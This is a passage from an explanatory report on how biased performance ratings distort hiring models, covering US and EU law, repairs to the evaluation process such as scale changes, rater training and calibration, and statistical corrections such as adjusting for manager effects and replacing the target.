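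Even a final rule rescinding the Guidelines would leave the same text in the Labor Department's regulations, and the EEOC says in its summary that the rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The duty to keep records is separate. DirectEmployers (2026) reported that the White House's regulatory office had renewed its approval for that record-keeping on 24 June, to run until June 2029. The EEOC's agenda included a proposal to end the duty, but the public must have a chance to comment first.

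The National Law Review considers it an open question whether courts would keep using the Guidelines' principles after a rescission. *Albemarle* could be cited on either side. The Court gave great weight to the EEOC's guidance at the time, so an employer could argue that the decision loses some of its force if the agency withdraws the Guidelines that replaced it. But the Court's objection to the supervisors' rankings makes sense without any guidance, because a correlation with those rankings can't show that a test predicts good work if nobody knows what the supervisors were judging.

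Whichever side wins, an employer with doubtful ratings has a legal reason to keep the original ratings, its instructions to managers and the results of any bias tests, because it may need them to defend itself.

### The European duty to examine training data

US law addresses biased ratings indirectly, when someone challenges the test that depends on them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates the training data itself. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used to recruit or select people, help decide promotions, or evaluate workers' performance. Some tools that produce ratings would therefore fall under the same rules as the hiring models trained on those ratings.

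Article 10 of the act requires developers of these systems to document where their data came from, how it was collected, and what they assume about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For a model trained on performance ratings, that means explaining why a rating should count as a measure of how well someone works. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The act emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, such as a model that chooses the employees whose ratings will train its next version.

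The EU has postponed these duties for hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will fall mainly on the developer, which may be a vendor with no access to the employer's managers. An employer that buys a system has a narrower duty to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A vendor can test whether ratings differ between groups, but to find out why, it will need the employer's records of who gave each rating and what work the rating was based on.

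Checking ratings for bias usually requires knowing which group each employee belongs to, but European law restricts the use of data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The act permits developers to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. It does not prescribe a particular correction, so a developer could propose matching distributions, as long as the result complied with EU discrimination law. The developer would still have to document what the ratings were supposed to measure, which an American employer can avoid by equalising its selection rates.

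## Repairing the evaluation process

Once an employer knows where its rating error comes from, it can change the step that produces it. A new rating scale won't help employees whose manager gives the best clients to other people. They need fairer assignments, which in turn won't help employees whose manager marks good work down. The table pairs the main repairs with the errors they address.

| Repair | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves | Main cost |
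|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer points on the scale | Small deductions made without a clear reason | Large deductions | Less detail about good workers |
| Defined behaviours and rater training | Managers' different ideas of good work | Favouritism, or a standard that itself favours one group | Writing standards, training time |
| Written reasons and outside review | Decisions a manager can't justify | Prejudices the reviewers share | Managers' and reviewers' time |
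| Calibration meetings | Some managers being stricter than others | Bias against part of a team | Meetings, more compressed ratings |
| Several independent raters | One manager's opinion of one employee | Bias that most raters share | Finding raters who know the work |
| Fairer allocation of tasks | Unequal chances to do good work or have it noticed | Bias in judging the work | Less freedom in staffing |

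### Changing the number of points on the scale

The best-known test of a new scale comes from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. Botelho, Jun and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025 and describe it in *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*. Customers originally rated each worker from one to five stars. White workers averaged 4.79 and non-white workers 4.72, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five-star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. The Rotman School of Management reports that white workers got top marks 86.9% of the time and non-white workers 83.4%. These small gaps affected earnings because workers with lower average ratings kept a smaller share of the revenue from later jobs. Non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

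The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. The data covered 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. After the change, 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' ratings were positive, and the income gap closed.

Botelho and colleagues think that a five-star scale lets customers slightly lower a non-white worker's rating while still feeling they gave a good one. With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, customers have to decide whether the work was good or bad. In online experiments with equivalent work, people who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, but their views affected their ratings less when they used thumbs.

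Rivera and Tilcsik (2019), in *Scaling Down Inequality*, studied a smaller change at a large North American university, which switched its student ratings of instructors from a 10-point scale to a 6-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, women got lower ratings than men on the 10-point scale, but the gap disappeared on the 6-point scale. Rivera and Tilcsik found the same result in an experiment where all participants read the same lecture transcript, with the instructor's gender and the rating scale varied at random. They argue that a 10 suggests brilliance, which people associate more readily with men, while a 6 out of 6 does not.

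An employer can check the wording of its own rating form for this problem. If the top rating is called "exceptional talent", managers may be judging whether someone fits their picture of a genius. A description of what the person did, such as "met every deadline and needed no rework", leaves less room for that, even if the scale keeps the same number of points.

### Whether a coarser scale removes bias or hides it

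A rating scale with fewer points may hide bias without reducing it. Customers could think as badly of non-white workers as before, but not badly enough to give a thumbs down.

By a rough calculation, this could explain about two thirds of the platform's improvement. Suppose customers' impressions follow a bell curve and anyone above a cutoff gets the top rating. White workers got top marks in 86.9% of ratings and non-white workers in 83.4%, which implies that impressions of non-white workers were lower by about 0.15 standard deviations. If impressions stayed the same and only the cutoff moved, so that 95.9% of white workers' ratings were positive, 94.4% of non-white workers' ratings would be positive. The gap would then fall from 3.5 percentage points to 1.5, compared with the actual fall to 0.5.

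The remaining third could be a real reduction in bias, chance, or the effect of a new question. Customers used the thumbs to say whether they would hire the contractor again, according to Customer Experience Dive, and someone can be willing to rehire a worker whose job they would rate four stars.

Another experiment gives better evidence of a real change. Botelho and colleagues kept the five-star scale but told some participants to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Participants with stronger racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar participants who didn't get the instruction. They could still use all five stars, so the scale can't have hidden the bias. The instruction changed how they used it. An employer could try the instruction first, since it costs almost nothing and keeps the detail of five-star ratings.

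The detail lost by replacing five stars with thumbs up or down matters more to an employer than to the platform. Rice Business reports the researchers' answer that the five-star scale added little precision, because 85% of customers already gave five stars. That is a fair point about customers choosing a plumber, but a company that trains a hiring model on its top performers can't find them if 95% of its employees have the same rating. Even if every rating is accurate, a 95–5 split correlates at only 0.47 with true performance, while a 50–50 split would correlate at 0.80.

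Botelho and colleagues suggest using several well-defined yes-or-no questions when more detail is needed. This can work very well if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose one question separates the bottom 16% of workers from the rest, another separates the top half from the bottom half, and a third picks out the top 16%. If managers answer accurately, the number of yeses correlates at 0.94 with true performance. However, the third question makes some bias possible again, because managers must decide who is outstanding.

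Large biases affect ratings even when the only options are thumbs up and thumbs down. If managers in the worked example gave a thumbs up whenever their impression of a worker was above the bottom 5% of fair ratings, 95% of A workers would get one, but only 74% of the B workers whose managers take off a full point would.

An employer can test whether a new scale has removed a bias or hidden it by running a names experiment with both scales. Managers rate identical files under A and B names, and a random half use the new scale. All of them then make a finer decision about the same employee, such as dividing a bonus. If managers who used the new scale give equal ratings but still give B names less money, the scale has hidden the bias. If the money is equal too, the scale has probably changed how they judge the work. The employer should also compare ratings with output, which they should match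 more closely if the scale removed bias and less closely if it discarded detail.

Neither of the studies above covered managers. The platform study included only male workers, and its raters were customers who met a worker for one job. Managers know employees for years and often influence their pay and promotion, so managers who can't express a bias in the rating could still act on it in those decisions.

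### Defined behaviours and rater training

Managers may disagree because each has a different idea of good work. To fix this, an employer can describe what poor, average and excellent work looks like on each part of the job, and teach managers to apply those descriptions. Psychologists call the teaching frame-of-reference training. Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, used a version that takes about 45 minutes:

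1. The trainer reads out the definition of each aspect of performance and the points on its scale.
2. The group discusses examples of behaviour at each level.
3. Everyone watches a practice video of someone doing some things well and others badly, and rates it.
4. The trainer writes the ratings on a whiteboard, the group discusses them, and the trainer explains which rating is right and why.

Two meta-analyses found that this makes raters more accurate. In the older one, by Woehr and Huffcutt, trained raters were more accurate by 0.83 standard deviations. The newer one, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), covered more than four times as many studies and found that the benefit depended on how researchers defined accuracy. Its overall figure was 0.50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera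 and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than 69% of untrained ones.

Most of this evidence comes from raters watching videos. Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies of 471 undergraduates, of whom 302 got the training and 169 watched a general film about assessing performance. All then rated two executives, one strong and one weak. The training helped most with recognising the weak one, which is useful for deciding who needs support but less useful for accurately identifying an employer's best people.

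Other kinds of rater training have a mixed record. Rater error training warns people about mistakes such as leniency. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found that it taught people about biases, but they also cite research in which avoiding these mistakes made ratings less accurate. A manager who has learned not to give too many high marks might, for example, lower some that employees deserve. In their own tests on 85 students and 42 employees, a programme combining four kinds of training brought ratings of an office worker's tasks closest to experts' ratings. It also improved the employees' ratings of how helpful the worker was to colleagues, but not the students'. Every group remembered events more accurately with practice, and training in observation made no further difference.

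Practice may also explain some of the benefit of frame-of-reference training. In an experiment in *Rater training*, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, even compared with a carefully designed control group. Earlier studies often lacked such a group, which made it easier for the training to look effective.

Results inside companies are more disappointing. In *Background to the Debate*, an exchange between psychologists about whether to abolish ratings, Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane argue that neither behaviour-based scales nor rater training has markedly improved ratings in organisations. Two researchers who had helped develop such scales found so little benefit that in 1980 they called for a moratorium on research into them. The three critics think that managers mostly know how to rate accurately but have reasons not to. A clearer definition of "excellent" won't stop a manager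 from inflating a rating to keep a valued employee.

Their criticism is strongest where ratings decide pay. A company that wants ratings only to train or check a hiring model can remove some of those reasons by collecting the ratings separately and promising managers that they won't affect anyone's pay. It still has to check that managers believe the promise.

The training can also spread group bias. It teaches managers to rate as experts do, and researchers measure accuracy by comparing trainees' ratings with the experts'. If the experts undervalue the way B workers lead a team, managers will learn the same error and agree on it. People from both groups should therefore help write the standards, and, where possible, the experts should score the practice material without knowing whose work it is.

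The training takes little time compared with what companies already spend on performance management. *Background to the Debate* cites an estimate that managers spend about 210 hours a year on it and employees about 40, at a total cost of more than $35 million for a company with 10,000 staff. A 45-minute session would add less than half a percent to those 210 hours. Preparing good examples for each type of job will probably cost more than the session itself.

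### General bias training

Many companies instead teach managers about prejudice in general. *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this approach with 3,016 employees of a global organisation. Some took a short online course and others a placebo course on a different subject. The researchers then measured attitudes and real decisions at work for up to 20 weeks. Among groups that had been less supportive of women, attitudes improved but behaviour did not. Behaviour changed somewhat among groups that already strongly supported women and so needed the course least.

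The sociologist Emilio Castilla also thinks diversity workshops have limited effect because companies hold them before they know what their specific problem is, Quartz reports. At the company in the worked example, a course for all managers would include those who already rate B workers accurately, and they might start raising B workers' marks to be safe. Awareness training may be worthwhile for other reasons, but an employer has little basis for assuming it has repaired the ratings.

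### Making managers explain their decisions

Castilla's evidence supports accountability. In *Accounting for the Gap*, Castilla (2015) studied almost 9,000 employees of a large private company. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad were getting smaller merit raises than US-born white men with the same performance rating, job, work unit and manager. The differences were small in any one year (about 0.4% of salary for women and for Black employees), but they could accumulate over a career.

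In 2004 the company changed how it set raises. Managers still rated their employees, but the heads of their units decided the raises and had to justify each amount on a form. A new committee monitored the decisions and gave senior executives reports that compared raises across units for employees with the same level of performance. Afterwards, the pay gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

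The company introduced all the measures at once, so the study can't show which one mattered or rule out the effects of other changes at the time. The later estimates are also imprecise. Among managers who were at the company both before and after 2004, the estimated penalty for Black employees was 0.4% before the change and 0.6% after, with a margin of error more than 20 times as wide. The gap may have closed, but this result doesn't show that it did. Castilla's analysis of all employees together is clearer evidence of improvement, because the differences between the two periods are statistically significant.

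For a hiring model, the more important limit is that the bias came after the rating. The distribution of ratings didn't differ significantly between groups before or after the change. A company that trained its model on those ratings would have gained nothing from the new procedures, while one that trained it on raises might have gained a lot.

An employer can apply the same idea to the ratings by requiring managers to name two or three pieces of work that support each rating, and having someone outside the team check a sample. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence fits the rating, not whether the manager's average ratings are equal across groups. Pressure to produce equal averages can make ratings less accurate. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* describes research by Leah Sheppard, who found that observers considered people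 more prejudiced if they criticised a woman's work. Managers who fear seeming prejudiced may give women softer feedback, which raises the women's ratings but gives them less chance to improve.

Companies can also reward managers for informative ratings. *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias* (2020) used several years of data from a professional service firm. Supervisors who strategically inflated their subordinates' ratings got lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more clearly between employees were more likely to be promoted. These incentives give managers a reason to be accurate, which training alone doesn't, but a manager can distinguish clearly between employees and still be biased.

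### Calibration meetings

Some of those rewards depend on the committees that run calibration meetings. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) found that committees in a large multinational changed a quarter of ratings. About 80% of the changes were downward, according to Strategic Finance's *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*, so the committees lowered roughly one rating in five and raised roughly one in twenty. They mainly lowered ratings given by generous supervisors and raised those given by strict ones, which made ratings more consistent across the company.

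*Employee performance evaluations can be improved with calibration committees* reports that the committees also compressed ratings, although Demeré considers their overall effect positive. A hiring model needs ratings that distinguish good workers from very good ones, and compression hides that difference.

Making supervisors' ratings consistent also doesn't guarantee fairness between groups. Suppose a manager in the example company takes a point off B workers' ratings and has a team that is half A and half B. The team's average will be half a point below everyone else's. If a committee adds half a point to every rating on the team, the average will match the others, but A workers will be rated half a point too high and B workers half a point too low, so the one-point gap between them will remain. If the whole team were B workers, the same method would add a full point to each rating and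 remove the error.

To address bias inside a team, the committee has to look at individual work. It can request work samples from employees near an important boundary, such as between a 4 and a 5, and rate the samples before it learns the employees' names or the manager's ratings. If the company keeps the ratings from before the meeting, it can check whether the committee's changes raised one group's ratings at equal output, and reverse the practice if the changes moved ratings further from the evidence.

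### Adding independent raters

A second rater helps most with noise. If any two raters correlate at r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Ratings* combined 132 samples using a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating. It found a correlation of 0.65 between supervisors' ratings, higher than the 0.52 in older work. The table shows what extra raters add under each correlation.

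| Raters | Reliability if r = 0.52 | Reliability if r = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The second rater brings most of the benefit. But averaging doesn't reduce the gap between groups if the extra raters are as likely to be biased as the first. Suppose one manager in five takes a point off B workers. If three managers chosen at random rate every B worker, the averaged ratings are still 0.2 too low overall, though the error is spread more evenly over the workers. Leaving noise aside, using the middle of the three ratings cuts the average error to about 0.1, because a single biased manager can't move it. But if four managers in five are biased, using the middle rating increases the average error from 0.8 to about 0.9. An employer should therefore run the names experiment before deciding how to combine ratings.

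Extra raters also have to know the employee's work. In *Background to the Debate*, Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane point out that companies often add raters in different roles, such as peers or customers, and that their disagreements may not cancel out because each rater sees different things. Project leaders who supervised the employee on different projects are usually better candidates than a second manager who has only heard about the employee.

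The raters must also be independent, so the employer has to hide earlier opinions from them, and hiding only some of those opinions may not be enough. At the firm that Kristal and colleagues studied, women usually rated themselves lower than men did, and women of colour rated themselves lowest, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Hiding these self-evaluations from managers for a year didn't narrow the gaps in managers' ratings, because managers still relied on the previous year's ratings. An employer that wants a fresh judgement has to hide both the self-evaluations and the earlier ratings until the manager has submitted a new rating.

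### Allocating tasks more fairly

If one group gets worse assignments, even accurate ratings will be lower for that group, and only a change in the work can fix this. If the employer records who got each assignment and who else was available, it can give every qualified employee a turn at the assignments that lead to high ratings. It can also add necessary but unnoticed work, such as covering for absent colleagues, to the rating form.

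Suppose two kinds of project are equally hard, but managers notice one kind more and rate the people who work on it half a point higher. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B get the more visible kind, group B's average rating is 0.15 points lower for equally good work. Giving 45% of each group the more visible projects closes the gap without changing how managers rate. Employees on the less visible projects are still underrated, though, so managers also need better information about that work.

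Evidence for this repair is mostly indirect. A computer can make some of these decisions, as the French grocery chain's scheduling program did, but minority cashiers there still performed worse on days with biased managers. In such cases, the employer has to change who supervises people or how managers treat them. Rotation may also make a team somewhat less efficient when someone new takes over a client. Assignments that teach skills take longest to affect ratings, because employees first have to learn from them.

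### Judging whether a repair worked

A smaller gap in ratings is weak evidence of success. A repair could narrow the gap by raising the wrong people's ratings, and accurate ratings may still show a real gap in performance. The employer should repeat the tests that found the bias, using new files that managers haven't seen.

These repeat tests need more people than the original ones. If different managers take part before and after the repair, showing that a bias of half a standard deviation has disappeared takes about 126 managers per version each time, twice as many per version as detecting the bias once. Using the same managers both times reduces the number needed, but they may guess the test's purpose.

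It also helps to introduce the repair in some randomly chosen departments first. The home-services platform and Castilla's company each made their changes everywhere at once, so researchers could only compare the periods before and after. With a staggered start, an employer can compare departments with and without the repair in the same year, under the same economic conditions and company policies. Kordsmeyer and colleagues found that gender differences in ratings varied with the gender mix of the department, which is another reason to look at departments separately.

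The next check is whether A and B workers with the same rating perform equally well later. In the example company, before any repair, a B worker rated 0 truly performs 0.38 better on average than an A worker rated 0, because some of the B workers rated 0 deserved a 1. The difference is 0.62 at a rating of −1 and 0.18 at a rating of 1. After a successful repair, all three differences should be close to zero. Comparing the correlation between ratings and performance in each group isn't enough, because deducting the same amount from every B worker's rating wouldn't change it.

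The later outcome has to come from a different source, such as a work test, checked output or a new manager who hasn't seen the rating. Benson and colleagues used later performance in this way to show that managers had underestimated women's potential. If the groups' true average performance differs, noise in the ratings will by itself produce a small difference in later outcomes between equally rated members of each group. The employer should allow for that difference before deciding that the repair failed.

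Bias can also move to a part of the process the employer isn't watching:

- **Comments.** Bias Interrupters' *Tools for Performance Evaluations* (2024) reports that 83% of Black men got praise for a "good attitude", compared with 46% of white men. If a hiring model reads the text of reviews, a difference like this can bring the bias back after the scores are equal.
- **Pay.** At Castilla's company, employees with equal ratings got unequal raises. An employer should compare raises at each rating level before and after the repair.
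- **Promotion.** A company that repairs only its performance ratings could leave bias in its ratings of potential, which is where women lost out at the retail chain.

If the gap in ratings closes but the gap in comments, raises or promotions grows, that suggests managers are expressing their bias there instead. If all four gaps narrow and employees' later work supports the new ratings, the managers' judgement itself has probably become less biased.

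### How long new ratings take, and what to do with old ones

With annual reviews, the first ratings from a new process arrive about a year after it starts. An employer needs roughly another year to see whether those ratings predicted later work, so a tested target for a hiring model takes about two years. Rating employees at the end of each project or quarter can produce enough data for an early version within a year, but checking the ratings against later work still takes time. That check is worth repeating in the second year, in case managers were more careful only while the process was new.

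Small companies may also have too few employees to measure the rating gap precisely. Estimating it to within 0.1 standard deviations takes nearly 800 employees in each group. Rating a smaller number of employees every quarter reduces noise in their individual ratings, but doesn't make those employees more representative of future ones.

Combining old and new ratings during this period would carry some of the old bias into the model. If half of the example company's training data comes from before the repair, B applicants still lose 0.25 on average when the model has access to group membership. The two sets of ratings may also use different units, and a 4 out of 5 has no exact equivalent in thumbs up or thumbs down. To learn how the two scales relate, the employer can have a random sample of managers rate employees on both forms for one review cycle, in random order and some weeks apart.

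The company should keep the old ratings on file unchanged, with the date and the version of the form. Managers shouldn't see them when they rate, and the company should stop using them as training labels or inputs until it has estimated their errors. It should also remove them from any formula that still affects people. Rice Business reports that the racial disparity on the home-services platform disappeared for new workers. Longer-serving workers could have years of ratings from the five-star scale in their averages, and a new scale doesn't correct those ratings.

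## Correcting the data after the measurement is understood

Until a repaired evaluation process produces enough new ratings, the company has only its old ones. Depending on what it knows about them, it can correct them, replace them with another measure or decide not to use them.

### What the company has to know first

The company needs to know how the error arose before it changes any rating, because adding points back can undo a markdown on the form but can't undo the effect of poor assignments.

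The company also needs to know whose ratings contain the error, which often matters more than knowing the error's exact size. If a manager takes off b points and the company adds c, the remaining error is b − c, which is smaller in size than the original error whenever c is between 0 and 2b. Adding less than 2 points therefore improves ratings from a manager who takes off 1 point, while adding any points to a fair manager's ratings makes them less accurate.

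The estimate has to come from a source other than the suspect ratings, such as blind-scored work. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking a measure against others that nobody has properly validated can give a false sense of security. Two scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending may agree closely because both use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Similarly, this year's ratings may agree with last year's because the same managers gave both.

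### Adjusting for strict and lenient managers

The simplest correction deals with managers who are equally strict or lenient with everyone. It assumes that

rating = worker's performance + manager's effect + noise

The effect is negative for a strict manager. Once the company has estimated it, it subtracts it from every rating that manager gave.

Estimating a manager's strictness is the hard part. Suppose one manager's ratings average 3.2 and another's average 3.8. The first manager may be 0.6 points stricter or may have a weaker team. If the managers have never rated the same people, both explanations fit the equation equally well. Suppose instead that ten employees have worked for both managers, and the first gave them an average of 3.0 and the second 3.4. The first manager appears to be 0.4 points stricter, which leaves 0.2 points as a real difference between the teams. This assumes that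 the ten employees worked equally well for both managers, which was not true of the French cashiers.

Ten employees are also too few for a precise answer. If a worker's two ratings typically differ by about a point for other reasons, the margin of error is about 0.6 points with ten shared workers and 0.3 with forty. Two managers with no shared workers can still be compared through a third who has rated some of each one's staff, but every extra link adds uncertainty. If a department has no such link to the rest of the company, putting its ratings on the same scale requires a further assumption.

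The assumption is usually that the teams are equally good on average. It is reasonable if a scheduling program assigned people to managers more or less at random, but not if senior managers chose their staff first. Alternatively, every manager can rate the same set of work samples, which creates the overlap that the old records lack.

### When a manager is strict with only one group

The company in the worked example has a different problem. If one of its biased managers has a team that is half A and half B, adjusting for the manager's overall strictness adds 0.5 to everyone's rating, which overrates A workers by 0.5 and leaves B workers underrated by 0.5. A calibration committee makes the same mistake when it raises the whole team's ratings.

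Shared workers don't solve this, because when the company compares the biased manager with a fair one, the estimate depends on which workers the two happen to share.

| Workers whom both managers rated | Estimated strictness | Error left in A ratings | Error left in B ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Half from each group | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| All from B | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The company can instead give each manager a separate effect on B workers:

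rating = performance + manager's effect + manager's extra effect on B workers + noise

An extra effect of −1 would explain this team's ratings perfectly, but so would an extra effect of 0 if the B workers performed a point worse than the A workers. To choose between these explanations, the company must either assume that the two groups are equally good or find an outside measure of their work. Another manager's ratings would work only if that manager is fair, because comparing the two managers' ratings wouldn't reveal a bias they share.

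Even when the assumption of equal performance is sound, one team is a small sample. Suppose the company assigned its staff at random, so that every manager has ten A workers and ten B workers. The difference between their average performances will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.45. If the company treats each manager's whole gap as bias, it will treat this luck as bias too. It can do better by moving each estimate towards the company-wide average, as Golman and Bhatia's Alice did with her employees. The deductions in the worked company average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.25, so

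estimated deduction = 0.5 + (manager's gap − 0.5) × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20)

A manager with a gap of 1 point gets an estimated deduction of 0.78, and one with no gap gets 0.22. The table compares this method with cruder corrections. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error in the managers' estimated deductions.

| What the company adds to B ratings | Typical error, 10 workers from each group per team | Typical error, 4 from each group |
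|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each manager's own gap | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Each manager's gap, moved towards the average | 0.33 | 0.41 |

In small teams, correcting each manager separately can therefore be worse than adding the flat 0.5 that matching would add, and no better than doing nothing. Both corrections change ratings by group, so the US limits on group-based adjustment may apply. Adjusting for a manager's general strictness avoids that problem because it treats everyone under that manager alike.

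A group term is easier to justify when the biased record is an input and the target is sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a medical example in which the input, family history, was underreported more for some racial groups than for others. A model that ignored race underpredicted Black participants' risk. Including race raised Black participants' share of the people in the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. The researchers could make this correction because they could compare predictions with actual illness. However, it corrects only on average and can't identify the individuals whose family histories were incomplete.

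### Replacing the target

If the company can't work out who was underrated, it may be able to train the model to predict something else. The best-documented example is a health-care model that predicted the cost of care instead of illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

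The model was fair when judged by cost, which it was built to predict. At the median risk score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. This was because a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions.

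Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same inputs, without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
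| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. It also nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model identified, without a quota or score matching. Doctors, who made the final decisions about most patients, had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black; the share would have been 29.2% if the same number of places had gone to the patients with the worst predicted health.

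The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, or by 84%. Part of that improvement is built in, because the new target includes health and the test counts chronic conditions. The paper describes a plan to use such a target in a later version of the product, not results from patient care. (Its often-quoted rise from 17.7% to 46.5% Black patients comes from a separate simulation, which swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the cutoff were equally ill.)

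A replacement target can have the same fault as the original. A chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so patients who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) addresses this in a model of diabetes risk by counting people as diabetic if they have a diagnosis or a blood test indicates the disease. The survey behind the data gave everyone the blood test, whether or not they had a regular doctor.

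An employer's nearest equivalent is a work test that every employee takes under the same conditions, with graders who don't know whose work they are scoring. Its main weakness is that it leaves out part of the construct, which Booth and colleagues call deficiency. A test of technical skill may be free of managers' prejudices and still not measure whether someone helps colleagues or finishes long projects. An employer that trains its model only on the test will then select applicants for only part of the job.

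Several targets may look defensible yet select different people. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) uses the same health data to examine this choice, including how to weigh a high error rate on one target against a low one on another when nobody knows which target is correct. An employer might be tempted to try several targets and keep the one whose hiring rates it likes. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends describing the ideal target before working with the data. An employer that does so can defend its choice by comparing how well each target measures the work.

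Researchers have also looked for signs of a bad target in the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity, which is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed between Black and white patients when the target was cost, but not significantly when the target was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed significantly with either target. An employer can use such a measure to decide which targets to examine, but a difference between groups is not in itself evidence that the target is wrong.

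### Keeping a faulty target but dropping inputs

Sometimes no better target is available for enough people. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that a model trained on a faulty target can improve if it has less information. The paper compares two models trained to predict medical costs. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients.

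They also prove when this happens for a model that is linear in the input in question. Leaving the input out makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, either of these holds:

- The input is unrelated to the true outcome but still helps predict the recorded one.
- The input is related to the true outcome in one direction and to the recorded outcome in the other.

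The résumé item in the example company, which predicted ratings but not performance, meets the first condition. If the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by random noise, the usual advice to use more inputs generally holds.

The company can't check these conditions from ratings alone, but it doesn't need a sound measure for every worker. The same paper suggests obtaining the true outcome for a smaller group and using it to choose between sets of inputs. In the worked example, the company would need to give roughly 460 workers an accurate work test to distinguish the unbiased model from the one that uses group membership (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45). That is a large project for most employers, but much smaller than testing a whole workforce.

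### Combining several indicators

An employer may have several imperfect measures and no good reason to trust one alone. It can treat each as

indicator = true performance + group's offset on that indicator + noise

An indicator's offset is the amount by which it misstates one group's performance relative to the other's. Combining indicators reduces noise, but it reduces bias only if their offsets differ. Suppose the managers who underrate B workers also give them poorer sales territories. B workers then score 0.5 lower in both ratings and sales, but equally well on a blind work test. If the two groups' true performance is equal, a simple average of the three indicators still underrates B workers by 0.33.

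A statistical model can estimate the offsets, but only after someone decides which indicator to trust. If the company assumes that the work test is unbiased, the estimated offsets are −0.5 in both the ratings and the sales, and the model removes them. If the company instead assumes that the three offsets average zero, the same three gaps give an estimate that B workers perform 0.33 worse and that the test overrates them.

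Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied this method to a public version of the health-care data. They first tried to correct a model that predicted cost by including race when they estimated it, then scoring every patient as if all were the same race. In the example company, this would remove the bias completely, because the model would assign the half-point penalty to group membership and then apply it to nobody. In the health data, it only slightly narrowed the racial difference in chronic conditions. One likely reason is that the inputs included patients' past use of care, which also depends on access.

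They then replaced cost with an estimate of health based on eight indicators, including blood pressure, kidney function, chronic conditions and cost. This removed most of the difference. The result is encouraging, but the test was not fully independent, because they judged the result by the number of chronic conditions, which was one of the eight indicators.

The model also estimated an offset for each indicator. At equal health, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than Black patients'. The number of active chronic conditions also had a clear racial offset, even though the 2019 study used it as its better target. (The paper's text and its table of offsets contradict each other about which group has the higher values. The earlier finding that Black patients cost less at equal levels of illness supports the text.) Adding the offset for cost made the model fit the data better, but the scores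 were no fairer than with the eight indicators alone.

All of this assumes that errors in different indicators are unrelated once true health is taken into account. A blood test and a hospital bill come close to meeting this assumption. A manager's rating, a bonus and a sales figure often don't, because the same manager influenced all three. One indicator the manager couldn't affect is therefore more useful to an employer than several the manager could.

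### How large an error would overturn a fairness finding

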